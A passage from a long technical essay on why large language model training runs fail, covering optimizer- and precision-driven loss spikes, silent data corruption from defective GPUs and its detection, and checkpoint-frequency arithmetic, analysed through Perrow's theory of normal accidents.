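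Stale averages also can't easily explain the spikes in Meta's 546-billion-parameter run, because its β₂ was already 0.95. Molybog and colleagues instead point to ε and describe a chain of events:

1. An early layer of the model learns useful features, and its gradients shrink far below ε.
2. Adam's updates for that layer become almost zero, so its weights stand still. Large batches contain little random variation, so successive gradients for the layer become nearly identical.
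3. The rest of the model keeps changing. Eventually a batch arrives that calls for a change in the early layer, and the layer's gradient jumps above ε.
4. The updates jump to full size. Adam moves most of the layer's weights by about the same amount, whatever the size of their gradients, so the combined step has little to do with the downhill direction.
5. The loss rises, and the next gradient is larger still.
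6. The gradients begin to vary widely, the updates return to normal, and the loss often falls back.

The jump in step 4 can be very large, even when the gradient stays so small that it would look like zero on an engineer's chart. With ε at its usual value of 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ gives an update about 1 percent of full size, while a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ gives one that is 91 percent of full size.

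Measurements from the run fit this account fairly well. Four layers had gradients below ε before the spikes that Molybog and colleagues examined, and the gradients of the early layers rose one step before the loss did. The theory also explains the replay test, because a batch that requires a change in an early layer is harmless if Adam has been updating that layer normally. But it doesn't explain why the loss sometimes fails to recover. Molybog and colleagues attribute the spikes to Adam because all the large experiments they knew of used it, and they admit they would need a comparable run with a different optimizer to confirm this. Google had in fact trained PaLM with a modified version of Adafactor, a related optimizer.

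The role of batch size is also unsettled. Molybog and colleagues expect spikes to be more likely with large batches, but the model of molecules spiked earlier with small ones. Chen and colleagues found that a slow kind of divergence also began earlier with small batches. The three teams may well have been studying different problems that produce similar loss curves.

### Numbers too large or too coarse

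Weights and gradients can also fall outside the range of the number format. FP16's narrow range probably contributed to OPT-175B's divergences. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), at Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI, had similar trouble with a 130-billion-parameter model and report more than 30 failed preliminary trials in *GLM-130B*. Attention scores grew beyond the largest number FP16 can hold, and spikes became more frequent as training went on. The team rejected BF16 because it used about 15 percent more memory in their tests and older processors didn't support it.

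After months of trials, they traced many of the collapses to the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Its gradients were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers early in training, and they fluctuated wildly. A spike in the gradient norm usually came a few steps before the collapse. The team's solution was to replace each embedding with

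α × embedding + (1 − α) × a copy of the embedding that passes back no gradient.

The two terms add up to the original embedding, so the model's output doesn't change. But the gradient flows back through only the first term, so it is multiplied by α. Setting α to 0.1 removed most of the spikes. The final run still diverged three times late in training, and the team responded by shrinking the gradient further. They found this remedy by trial and error, so it is better evidence of where the instability appeared than of what caused it.

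PaLM's loss spiked even though it used BF16, so BF16's wide range does not guarantee stability. Chen and colleagues have shown that BF16's low precision can cause a different kind of failure, which they call a time-bomb spike. It is a divergence rather than a spike, because the run looks healthy for most of training and then deteriorates permanently.

The problem begins in the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a logit. Adam tends to push all these logits in the same direction. In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, two tokens with logits of 1.5 and 0.5 get probabilities of 73 and 27 percent, and adding 1,000 to both logits would not change that. But near 1,000, BF16 can represent only multiples of 4, so both logits round to 1,000 and each token gets a probability of 50 percent.

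Chen and colleagues tested this on models with 28 million parameters, trained for about 28 times as long as the usual rule of thumb recommends. Runs that used BF16 throughout the last layer failed first. Runs that stored that layer's weights in 32 bits but calculated in BF16 failed later, and runs that used 32 bits for both stayed stable with all five random seeds. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. This is strong evidence that precision matters, because the researchers changed it directly.

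Several remedies work without the extra computing resources that 32-bit arithmetic needs. The oldest is z-loss, which Google's engineers introduced with PaLM. It adds λ (log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of exp(logit) over all tokens and λ is typically 0.0001. This slightly penalizes the model when its logits drift. Another method subtracts the average from the last layer's weights after every step. Chen and colleagues propose training that layer with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum, which causes no drift. All three methods kept the rounding error small in tests, but the tests used small models and high learning rates, so the results may not carry over to ordinary large runs.

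### Reports of stable and unstable runs

Since 2022, several developers have reported runs with little or no trouble. Meta never had to correct a divergence in Llama 3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a larger model on 14.8 trillion tokens without any "irrecoverable loss spikes" or rollbacks, though this wording allows for spikes that went away by themselves. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, meaning that many of its layers consist of separate sub-networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

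This is more notable because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, which has only eight bits per number. It first compared FP8 with BF16 on smaller models, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a relative accuracy loss below 0.25 percent. Its engineers also had to work around the limited precision of NVIDIA's processors, which add up FP8 products with only about 14 bits. According to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), they moved the running sums into 32-bit numbers after every four instructions and gave each group of 128 values its own scaling factor. The paper argues that nobody would have done this extra work if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough.

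Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, claims that Kimi K2 trained with no loss spikes. Its engineers used Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each table of weights as a whole instead of one weight at a time. Muon learns in fewer steps than Adam, but *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) notes that attention logits can grow without limit in training at this scale. Moonshot therefore added a safeguard called QK-Clip and named the combination MuonClip. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a later model trained with the same method, explains that the program finds the largest attention logit in every head after each update. If it exceeds a limit, the program scales down that head's query and key weights. With Kimi K2's limit of 100, a head whose largest logit reached 400 could have both sets of weights halved, which would bring that logit back to 100.

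These are developers' claims about their own products, and stable runs may be more likely to get published. Later events cast doubt on the view that engineers have largely solved the problem, which these claims would otherwise support.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "notable instability challenges" in training the successor to DeepSeek-V3. Going back to a checkpoint stopped the loss spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek's engineers found that the spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make these worse. As one remedy, the training program detects a spike, goes back a short way, and temporarily stops updating the router in step with the rest of the model. The engineers also limited some values inside the experts to between −10 and 10. Together these measures kept training stable. A company has little reason to exaggerate such difficulties, so this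 admission deserves more weight than a claim of a smooth run.

The Institute of Foundation Models, whose K2 series is unrelated to Kimi K2, reports spikes in two generations of models. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that most occurred in the first 40 percent of training, although a severe one occurred at around step 464,000. The team went back to a checkpoint only when a spike was wide and looked damaging. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), only 52 percent of the spikes in the most comparable model occurred in the first 40 percent of training. The gradient norm gave little warning of spikes, unlike in the training of GLM-130B. Engineers therefore can't assume that a run is safe after the early phase, or that they can predict spikes from the gradient norm.

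In another recent case, a safeguard was part of the problem. Developers of an experimental model copied a form of query and key normalization from an earlier open model, but the attention logits kept growing. They tried different combinations of optimizer and normalization, and *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to an interaction between the two. The optimizer, Muon, updates several attention heads together, while the copied normalization controls only their combined size, so a few heads could grow at the expense of the rest. Normalizing each head separately solved the problem. Wortsman and colleagues had found in 2023 that normalization worked better head by head, though they hadn't tested it with Muon.

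### Whether anything failed

The following table applies the four tests to these cases, and like the earlier one it is an interpretation.

| Case | Damage beyond a unit | More than one failure | Unanticipated interaction | Not understood for a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM: the spikes | Slight, as discarded steps | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-130B: overflow and embedding gradients | Yes | Arguable | Partly | Yes |
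| Small models: time-bomb divergences | Yes, but deliberately provoked | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| NCP-ArchPreview: optimizer and normalization | Unclear | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4: the expert layers | Yes, as repeated rollbacks | Not shown | Yes | Yes |

Loss spikes often do little damage. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model trained on text, molecules and proteins, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on data held back from training and found no meaningful difference. Such a spike is closer to an incident than an accident, even though the loss curve looks alarming. By contrast, the loss for the model of molecules did not recover without intervention, and a team that missed the jump would have kept paying for a run that could no longer succeed.

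It is much harder to say what failed. In PaLM's case, the machines apparently worked, and the batches caused no spikes when the model trained on them again. The learning rate is a possible culprit, because a much lower one prevents many spikes. But in the model of molecules, lowering it that far also slowed learning and left the final loss higher. Engineers might reasonably keep the higher rate even if they knew a spike was coming, so it isn't a failure under the rule of counting only what they would have corrected beforehand. The loss of the model with two weights also spikes, even though there is no data to corrupt and no hardware fault. At most, someone chose too large a step for the starting point.

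So a spike can occur without any failed component, or with a single questionable setting such as ε. Perrow's definition of a system accident requires several failures, so most spikes don't qualify, even when the interaction behind them is surprising. They fit better with the view of Nancy Leveson, one of Perrow's critics, that accidents can happen while every component works as intended.

Time-bomb divergences come closest to Perrow's definition. The drift in the logits is harmless by itself, and so is BF16's rounding while the logits are small, but together they make the run diverge. An engineer who understood the problem would correct one or the other. If both count as design failures, this is the kind of combination Perrow described. However, the evidence comes from experiments that researchers set up to fail, and nobody has shown that this happened in a large production run.

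There is a good case that such interactions aren't inevitable. Wortsman and colleagues predicted a divergence from experiments that took little compute, while operators of a nuclear plant could hardly predict a meltdown by experiment. Chen and colleagues found that a small change, adding adjustable scale factors to the normalization layers, greatly reduced fast spikes in five matched pairs of runs. On this evidence, spikes look like ordinary engineering defects that people remove once they understand them.

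But developers keep changing the design. They understood attention logits well by 2023, but the logits became a problem again when they adopted Muon. DeepSeek trained one large mixture-of-experts model without a rollback, then ran into new trouble with the next. This supports a weaker version of Perrow's claim, in which no particular spike is inevitable but new designs will probably keep producing unfamiliar ones. Safeguards can also have side effects. When the MUON-RT researchers applied QK-Clip to a model whose logits weren't growing, the model did worse.

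DeepSeek's automatic rollback suggests that engineers can control spikes without fully understanding them. It responds to the spike itself, whatever the cause, so it misses damage that never shows up in the loss.

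## Silent data corruption in production and in experiments

DeepSeek's rollback responds to a visible spike, but a faulty processor can give wrong results for a long time without causing one. Engineers first found this problem outside AI, in the ordinary processors (CPUs) that do most of a data centre's work, and two 2021 papers described it.

*Silent data corruptions at scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes CPUs at Meta that gave incorrect answers without reporting an error. These faults came from timing errors, variation in manufacturing, or wear, and they occurred more often and more consistently than the temporary errors that radiation can cause in any computer by flipping a bit. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem at Google and calls the faulty cores (processing units on a CPU) "mercurial". Both companies were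 finding a few such cores per several thousand machines.

Manufacturers' tests had missed these defects. *Cores that don't count* points out that most software assumes a processor either works or stops. A defect may affect only one component of a core, so a small change to a program can make that core much more or less reliable. A few bad cores may do limited harm when each machine handles separate requests, but in a training run every processor contributes to every update, so one bad processor can affect the whole model.

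### How often it happens in training

Meta attributed 6 of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe running a detection system called AEGIS during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. It found 18 incidents, which they traced to 13 faulty GPUs.

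ByteDance's rate is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, so a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. The Llama 3 rate is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but six events are too few to show that Meta's hardware was any better. Meta's count is also probably too low, because any table of interruptions includes corruption only if somebody noticed it and stopped the run. Lei and colleagues found that most of their incidents did not trigger the usual checks in the training software, such as those for NaN or infinite values.

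### Twenty-three defective GPUs

The most detailed study of the faulty processors themselves also comes from ByteDance. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 GPUs that the company had removed from its clusters. Thirteen had disrupted training jobs, and the other ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads.

Standard tests are much less effective. GPU-Burn, a common stress test, detected 20 percent of the defective GPUs, and hardware diagnostic tools detected 30 percent. The best offline method, which searches for inputs likely to expose an error, detected 37.5 percent. Lei and colleagues, at the same company, say that NVIDIA's diagnostic suite finds about 70 percent, citing earlier work by Wan and colleagues. Neither paper explains the difference. It may come from how the teams chose their GPUs, because including processors that had passed routine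 checks before they spoiled a job would make those checks seem less effective.

Burn-in tests before deployment caught 25 percent of the defects. Another 25 percent appeared within two months of use, 10 percent within six months, and the remaining 40 percent at around a year. Once a GPU had started to make errors, its error rate usually rose. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until they calculate wrongly.

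Zheng and colleagues conclude that ageing is the main cause. The dates alone don't prove this, since a GPU could have a defect from the start that no workload triggers for eleven months. But the rising error rates support the conclusion, as does evidence from Ma and colleagues, who confirmed that some of their faulty servers had passed the same tests before being used for training.

Each defect also tended to appear only in certain operations. A GPU runs a small program called a kernel for each operation, and the researchers recorded the kernel in which each of the 23 GPUs first went wrong. Only four first failed in ordinary matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time in training. The others first failed in operations that included attention, normalization, the routing of tokens to experts, and the calculation of an average. The four GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication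 all gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, so a test that used only 16-bit numbers would have passed them. Three of the four failed in FP32, and three in a 64-bit format.

Errors could also depend on the input values. The researchers gave three defective GPUs the same multiplication with inputs of different sizes. In FP32, two of them made errors at every size, while the third made errors only within certain ranges, and these were smaller than 0.001. Lei and colleagues saw a similar pattern, and also found one GPU that returned a value near zero, a large positive number, or infinity on different occasions when the correct result was a large negative number.

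The measurements that operators normally watch did not reveal the corruption. Clock speeds and temperatures looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs, and counts of memory errors did not correlate with the corruption. GPU memory uses extra bits to detect and repair small errors in stored numbers, but these numbers were calculated incorrectly before they were stored.

### Two cases that looked like software

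One of ByteDance's cases began in a mixture-of-experts model. Before sending tokens to their experts, the program counts how many each expert will receive and reserves memory accordingly. Suppose two experts should receive two tokens each. If a defective GPU returns counts of 3 and 2, the program later tries to divide the four tokens into groups of three and two, and it crashes with a shape-mismatch error.

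That message refers to a correct line of code. The corruption happened in an earlier kernel, which produced counts that looked like ordinary whole numbers. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar case in which a GPU miscalculates a remainder. The result should point to an entry in the model's table of tokens, but it points past the end, and the job crashes with a memory-access error. Engineers who see either message look for a software bug. The researchers report that such searches often take days or weeks, and that people usually suspect the hardware only after they have run out of other explanations.

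The other case was a loss spike. Engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster:

- Run 1 spiked sharply, and run 2 had a similar spike.
- Runs 3 and 4 went smoothly.
- Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, at completely different steps from the earlier failures.

After two runs, the spike looked like a reproducible problem with the code or the data, but after four it seemed to have gone away. The pattern became clear only in later runs, because a spike that depends on the batch and the state of the model should return at about the same point. The engineers stopped training, took the suspect machines offline, and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

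Ten runs were enough because this GPU failed often, but others fail far less often. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and the loss differed in one run. Across ByteDance's confirmed cases, the share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from one in 100 million to 100 percent. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault visibly affects one step in 10,000, finding it by ordinary replay takes nearly three times as much computation as the entire training run.

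### Why reruns and close inspection mislead

Checking a suspect GPU by repeating its calculation on healthy hardware is difficult because healthy hardware doesn't normally give identical results either. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. Near 1,000, the BF16 number format can hold only multiples of 4, so adding 1.5 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 1.5 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 1.5s first gives 3, and 1,000 plus 3 rounds to 1,004.

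In a large job, the order in which gradients are added can change from one day to the next, because the communication library may reroute its collective operations when a network card fails or a link slows down. Zheng and colleagues trained the same model with five network layouts and found that the layout alone noticeably changed the loss, even though no numbers were corrupted in any of the runs.

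Repeating the job on fewer machines is cheaper than tying up 10,000 GPUs to test one, but it makes a defective GPU even harder to detect. The training software divides the work differently at a different scale and may choose other kernels, which also changes the results. When the researchers compared runs on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs, the difference in loss was larger than the one a defective GPU caused at a fixed scale.

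Monitoring a computation in more detail can suppress the fault. When the researchers recorded detailed intermediate results on two defective GPUs, both made fewer errors than before because the recording had changed the timing of the work. The recording also produced NaN values that had never appeared in the original run. Ma and colleagues had the same difficulty on other machines. One of their faulty servers produced a wrong gradient at every step when they compared results once per step, but it rarely made an error when they paused to compare results inside every layer. They suspect that the pauses reduced the load on the processors.

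The remaining option is to monitor the loss, which adds no overhead but responds weakly to corruption. When Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by as much as 10 percent, the loss initially changed by less than 5 percent. In a test with injected faults, monitoring the loss caught only 16 percent of them, on average 127 steps late.

### Deterministic replay and the two-stage search

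ByteDance's solution is deterministic replay, re-running training steps so that healthy hardware gives bit-for-bit identical results. The data order can still be random, but the program records or regenerates the random choices. Engineers also select kernels that always add in the same order and fix the route and sequence of every collective operation. ByteDance uses these settings all the time because a replay is useful only if it repeats the original run exactly. The effect on speed was less than 0.01 percent, and debugging time fell by 70 percent.

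The search itself, which Zheng and colleagues call SDCHunter, has two stages because checking everything at once is too slow. Verifying the output of every kernel would make training take nearly eight times as long. Checking only the data that passes between groups of processors adds about 4 percent, but can't show which operation went wrong. So the system uses the cheap check first:

1. When something suspicious happens, the system returns to the latest checkpoint and divides the copies of the model into two halves. It gives both halves the same data.
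2. As results pass from one group of layers to the next, it computes a short fingerprint of them. Healthy halves produce identical fingerprints.
3. If two fingerprints differ and it is unclear which is right, a third copy on spare healthy machines settles the matter.
4. The engineers remove the suspect group, and training resumes without it.
5. Away from the main job, the system replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one. It compares every intermediate result until it finds the first that differs, which identifies the GPU.
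6. It then replays the same work many times to confirm the defect.

The first stage takes fewer than 100 training steps. Zheng and colleagues report that jobs resume within an hour and that confirming the faulty GPU takes less than another hour, compared with several days previously. They credit the system with 40 successes, which they describe in some places as incidents and in others as defective GPUs.

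They also claim that the system detected every confirmed defective GPU, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because a GPU whose fault never appeared in any replay would not be counted as confirmed. When the researchers injected faults themselves, and so knew the true number, the system found 91 percent. A search of 100 steps also seems unlikely to catch a GPU that fails in one replay out of 100 million, unless that figure refers to much smaller pieces of work.

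A bigger limitation is that the search starts only after somebody notices a problem. AEGIS tries to fill this gap by checking calculations as training proceeds. For matrices A and B it can use the identity

(A × B) × **1** = A × (B × **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The right-hand side needs far less arithmetic than the full product, so it serves as a cheap check on the left. In low-precision formats, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on healthy GPUs. AEGIS therefore treats a mismatch only as a reason for suspicion, repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and compares the two results bit for bit. It also compares calculations that training already performs twice to save memory.

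Lei and colleagues report that AEGIS reduced training speed by 0.86 percent. After they introduced it, other methods found only one further case in these jobs. But Ma and colleagues found that a similar checksum could not reliably detect the faults on their servers. A possible explanation is that many defects lie outside matrix multiplication, as they did on most of ByteDance's 23 GPUs. Google also uses deterministic replay to isolate wrong calculations, according to Zheng and colleagues, but has disclosed few details of how it works.

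### Healthy and faulty machines side by side

Finding a defective GPU doesn't show how it affected the model. Ma and colleagues studied these effects using 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both at the same time, using a compiler that fixes the order of every instruction. All the healthy servers gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the fault.

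To measure individual errors, the researchers compared the two servers' results after each part of a layer, then overwrote the faulty server's values with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. On the worst server, about 3 percent of the values in the attention calculations were wrong. The share was less than one in a hundred trillion on the least affected server that showed errors, and three servers made no errors in this test. The errors came in bursts, separated by long periods without any. Some values were far off, in one case by a factor of trillions.

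These errors had little effect on the gradient as a whole. In the worst case, the faulty gradient differed from the correct one by 5.1 percent of the correct gradient's norm.

The researchers then let the models on the faulty servers train without correction. The loss stayed nearly identical on all of them, but their weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy copy. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model began to drift too. Models on servers with frequent errors drifted about as fast as those on servers with rare ones. Ma and colleagues infer that the fault only starts the divergence and that training itself amplifies it.

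This drift is hard to call harmful. The researchers also adapted an existing 7-billion-parameter model to six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most faulty servers, the resulting model was about as accurate as the one from a healthy server. The two gave different answers to some questions, but no more often than two models trained on healthy servers with the data in different orders.

On several servers, however, the loss spiked during this adaptation and then recovered. On one server, it spiked near the end of training on a set of questions called CosmosQA, and accuracy fell from 91 percent to zero. The same server produced normal models on other sets. Another server made frequent errors but caused no spike, so the frequency of errors was a poor guide to the harm.

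In a follow-up, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) used 12 faulty servers from a cloud provider and varied the training settings. Their results suggest which settings do make a difference. β₂ controls how slowly the Adam optimizer forgets the size of past gradients.

| Learning rate | β₂ | Final loss on a healthy server | Worst result on a faulty server | Faulty servers clearly worse |
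|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.675 | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.635 | 0.32% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.613 | Training diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.704 | 0.27% higher | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.758 | 3.08% higher | 6 |

"Clearly worse" means a final loss more than 0.5 percent higher. With gentle settings, the faults had little effect. With a high learning rate or a large β₂, training was already somewhat unstable on healthy hardware, and the same faults made it much worse. Training was most vulnerable in its early phase. When runs on the faulty servers started from a healthy checkpoint taken after that phase, the high learning rate caused almost no extra loss.

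This finding makes it harder to tell hardware faults from unstable learning. Engineers who lower the learning rate after a loss spike may see no further spikes and conclude that the rate was the cause, even though a defective GPU is still returning wrong numbers.

### Injected faults

Defective servers are scarce, and nobody can choose where or when they fail, so other researchers deliberately flip bits in healthy hardware. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) did this in models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on a single GPU. They altered the inputs to matrix multiplications and restored the original values immediately afterwards.

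Only bit flips in a number's exponent had a measurable effect, because they can change its value far more than flips in the fraction can. In BF16, for example, flipping the highest fraction bit of a gradient of 0.001 changes it to about 0.0015, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 3 × 10³⁵.

Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did far more harm than faults in the forward pass. They also exposed a weakness in gradient clipping, which shrinks an oversized gradient by multiplying it by the limit divided by the norm. Computing the norm involves squaring the gradients, so it can overflow to infinity even if every gradient is finite. The limit divided by infinity is zero, so clipping then multiplies every gradient by zero. The optimizer still updates the weights, but only from its average of past gradients, without any information from the current batch.

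Altenbernd and colleagues describe this as an unintended interaction. They expect it to be worse in a large run, where one processor's bad gradient enters the shared average and would cancel the work of thousands of others for that step, but they did not test this. Removing the clipping does not solve the problem. In their experiment without it, one corrupted gradient made Adam's average of squared gradients infinite, and since Adam divides by the square root of that average, the affected weights stopped changing.

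On average, each injected fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. The researchers then added a detector that checks for sudden jumps in the size of the updates and repeats any suspicious step. With the detector, the final loss returned to normal and training slowed by about 1 percent.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the output of one component at a time in two models of about 130 million parameters. It measured the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end of the test, which lasted about 800 steps for one model and 950 for the other. Errors in the queries and keys, which decide where the model directs its attention, barely changed the loss at first but left the most lasting damage of any part of the forward pass. Errors in most other parts caused a larger jump that later faded. The softmax helps explain the difference because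 it turns even a huge error in a query into attention shares between 0 and 1. The values after it look normal, but the model attends to the wrong tokens and learns from them.

In the backward pass, the location of an error mattered less than the size of the gradient. Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, and small gradients have more zeros in their exponents, so a random flip is more likely to inflate them. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divide the factor out afterwards, which makes a flip more likely to shrink a gradient than to inflate it. FP16 training uses the same technique, known as loss scaling. They also recalculate the queries and keys in every layer and monitor the outputs of four layers. Together, these measures kept models of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters close to their normal course and reduced speed by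 2 to 7 percent.

The two studies seem to disagree about faults in the forward pass, where Altenbernd and colleagues saw almost no effect on the final loss. But Xia and colleagues could detect smaller changes, because they compared runs that started from the same checkpoint. Without faults, the final losses of those runs differed by less than 0.0005. The normal variation in Altenbernd and colleagues' study was about ten times as large, so they could easily have missed a small lasting change.

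### Limits of the small experiments

| Study | Source of the errors | Largest model | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 23 defective GPUs | Production models | ByteDance's clusters |
| Ma and colleagues | 15 defective servers | 7 billion parameters or slightly more | One server |
| Pei and colleagues | 12 defective servers | A few billion parameters | One server |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Injected faults | 1.3 billion parameters | One GPU |
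| Xia and colleagues | Injected faults | About 1 billion parameters | Six GPUs |

Fault-injection experiments show what a chosen kind of error would do, but not how often real hardware produces it. Altenbernd and colleagues call their experiments stress tests because they injected faults far more often than faults occur in production. Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in each of up to 100,000 numbers at a time, a pattern of errors that no study of real GPUs reports.

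The injected faults were also temporary. Both teams repeated suspect calculations with the fault switched off, so the repeat was always correct. Lei and colleagues traced every incident in their data to a permanent defect that recurred on the same GPU, and some of ByteDance's GPUs produced errors in every replay. A GPU like this may produce the same error when it repeats a calculation, so the repeat would sometimes have to run on a different processor.

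Training a small model without errors is weak evidence that a server is sound, because a small model may not trigger the defect. Pei and colleagues had a server that made no errors when they trained a model with layers 1,024 numbers wide, but made errors at a width of 2,048. Another server worked perfectly with their standard model, but at a width of 6,144 the gradients grew until the loss became NaN, and skipping the steps that contained NaN only delayed the failure. A larger model may use parts of the chip that a smaller one leaves idle, or may load the chip more heavily.

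In another respect, the small experiments probably exaggerate the danger. Every calculation in Ma and colleagues' test ran on the faulty server. In a setup like Llama 3's, with 128 copies of the model, a faulty server would affect only one copy, and averaging the gradients would divide its error by 128. The worst gradient error they measured would shrink from about 5 percent to roughly 0.04 percent. But averaging gives little protection against a value wrong by a factor of trillions. None of these controlled experiments included a collective operation across thousands of processors, so they can't show which effect matters more in a large run.

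### One broken chip or a hidden interaction

The following ratings are again an interpretation.

| Case | Damage beyond a unit | More than one failure | Unanticipated interaction | Not understood for a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance: the corrupted token count | Only as lost time | No | Arguable | Yes |
| ByteDance: the ten runs | Yes, as spoiled runs | Not shown | Arguable | Yes |
| Paired servers: drifting weights | Doubtful | No | Arguable | Partly |
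| Faulty servers with a high learning rate | Yes, but deliberately provoked | No | Arguable | Partly |
| Injected faults: clipping to zero | Slight, as discarded steps | Arguable | Yes | Not shown |

There is a strong case for calling these component failures. Each of ByteDance's confirmed incidents came from a particular defective chip, and Zheng and colleagues regard such chips as rare and independent of each other. The trouble stops once engineers remove the chip, and only one component has failed, however long they take to find it. The high learning rate in Pei and colleagues' experiment wasn't a second failure, because it gave the best result on healthy hardware and an engineer would have had no reason to correct it.

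The opposing view focuses on what happens between the fault and the symptom. A wrong remainder in one kernel causes a memory error in another whose code is correct. Fused kernels, which perform several operations at once, hide the intermediate values. In ByteDance's mixture-of-experts models, they also combine calculation with communication, so what the experts send each other can't be inspected in the search for the fault. A collective operation then spreads the error to every copy of the model within the same step. The engineers' main gauge, the loss, also moves when nothing is wrong. Nobody planned this path or can see it at the time, which is close to Perrow's description of a complex interaction. The oil on the Mississippi tanker likewise reached the engine room by a route that was not one of the ship's working connections.

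This is a fair description of the system, and a reason to place training runs closer to the complex and tightly coupled corner of Perrow's chart than their uniform hardware would suggest. But it doesn't make each incident a normal accident, because Perrow's definition requires several failures to interact, and here a single failure passes through parts that are working as designed.

One could look for the missing failures in the defences. ByteDance made its training deterministic with almost no loss of speed, so it would presumably have done this sooner had it known the benefit, and by that standard the earlier design was a failure. Acceptance tests that missed most of the defective GPUs were failures too. These gaps let the corruption last longer, which may be enough if a run saves damaged weights in the meantime. At Three Mile Island, however, the misleading indicator light not only delayed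 the diagnosis but also led the operators to take steps that made the accident worse. ByteDance's reports describe engineers who spent weeks searching sound code for bugs, which wasted their time and a lot of computing power, but there is no sign that it damaged a model.

Clipping to zero is the best candidate for an interaction between two failures. A defective chip produces an enormous gradient, and the clipping safeguard, which has a flaw that engineers would want to fix, then makes every processor in the run lose a step. So far, researchers have produced this only by injecting faults on one GPU. Even a large run would directly lose only a few seconds of work each time it happened.

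## Whether checkpoints, spare machines and automatic restarts remove the danger

Engineers can return a run to a checkpoint from before the trouble began, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island couldn't return the core to its state an hour earlier. This is the best reason to doubt that training failures are normal accidents. Engineers also don't have to understand a failure before they act. ByteDance, for example, removes suspect machines before looking for a cause, which would be reckless in a chemical plant.

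This protection has a cost, and part of it is easy to calculate.

### How often to save

In 1974 John Young published a rule for balancing the time spent on saves against the work repeated after a failure, and John Daly refined it in 2006. Let c be the time a save takes, t the time between saves, and M the mean time to failure. A failure strikes halfway between two saves on average, so it destroys t/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The share of time lost is therefore

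loss = c/t + t/(2M).

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

t = √(2cM), with a loss of √(2c/M).

Llama 3's training run had a mean time to failure of about 3.1 hours. If each checkpoint stops training for 60 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints is about 19 minutes, and the run loses 10 percent of its time, not counting restarts. If each checkpoint takes 2.5 seconds, the best interval falls to about 4 minutes and the loss to 2 percent.

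A run loses little time by missing the best checkpoint interval. Saving half as often as the rule recommends increases the lost time by only a quarter. On the B200 cluster, Lablup estimated a mean time to failure of 56.2 hours and a save time of 18 seconds, so the rule recommends saving every 45 minutes. For most of the run the actual interval was 133.5 minutes, and an estimated 2.2 percent of the time was lost instead of 1.3 percent.

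The rule assumes that failures arrive at random. In Lablup's records, however, operators who stopped a job on purpose often did so just after a save and lost a few minutes, while some unexpected failures set training back two or three hours. The rule also ignores restart time and assumes that the checkpoint is good.

### What Epoch AI's 1 percent covers

Epoch AI uses the same rule to argue that hardware failures won't limit the size of training runs. It estimates that Llama 3's weights and optimizer state took up 4,860 gigabytes, which Meta's storage could save in about 2.4 seconds. At that speed, the run would lose 2.1 percent of its time.

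Epoch also gives the loss as roughly 1 percent, which is the same loss measured in model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the processors' peak arithmetic speed that training uses. Epoch takes Llama 3's MFU to be 41 percent. Losing 2.1 percent of the running time lowers it to 40.1 percent, a drop of about one percentage point.

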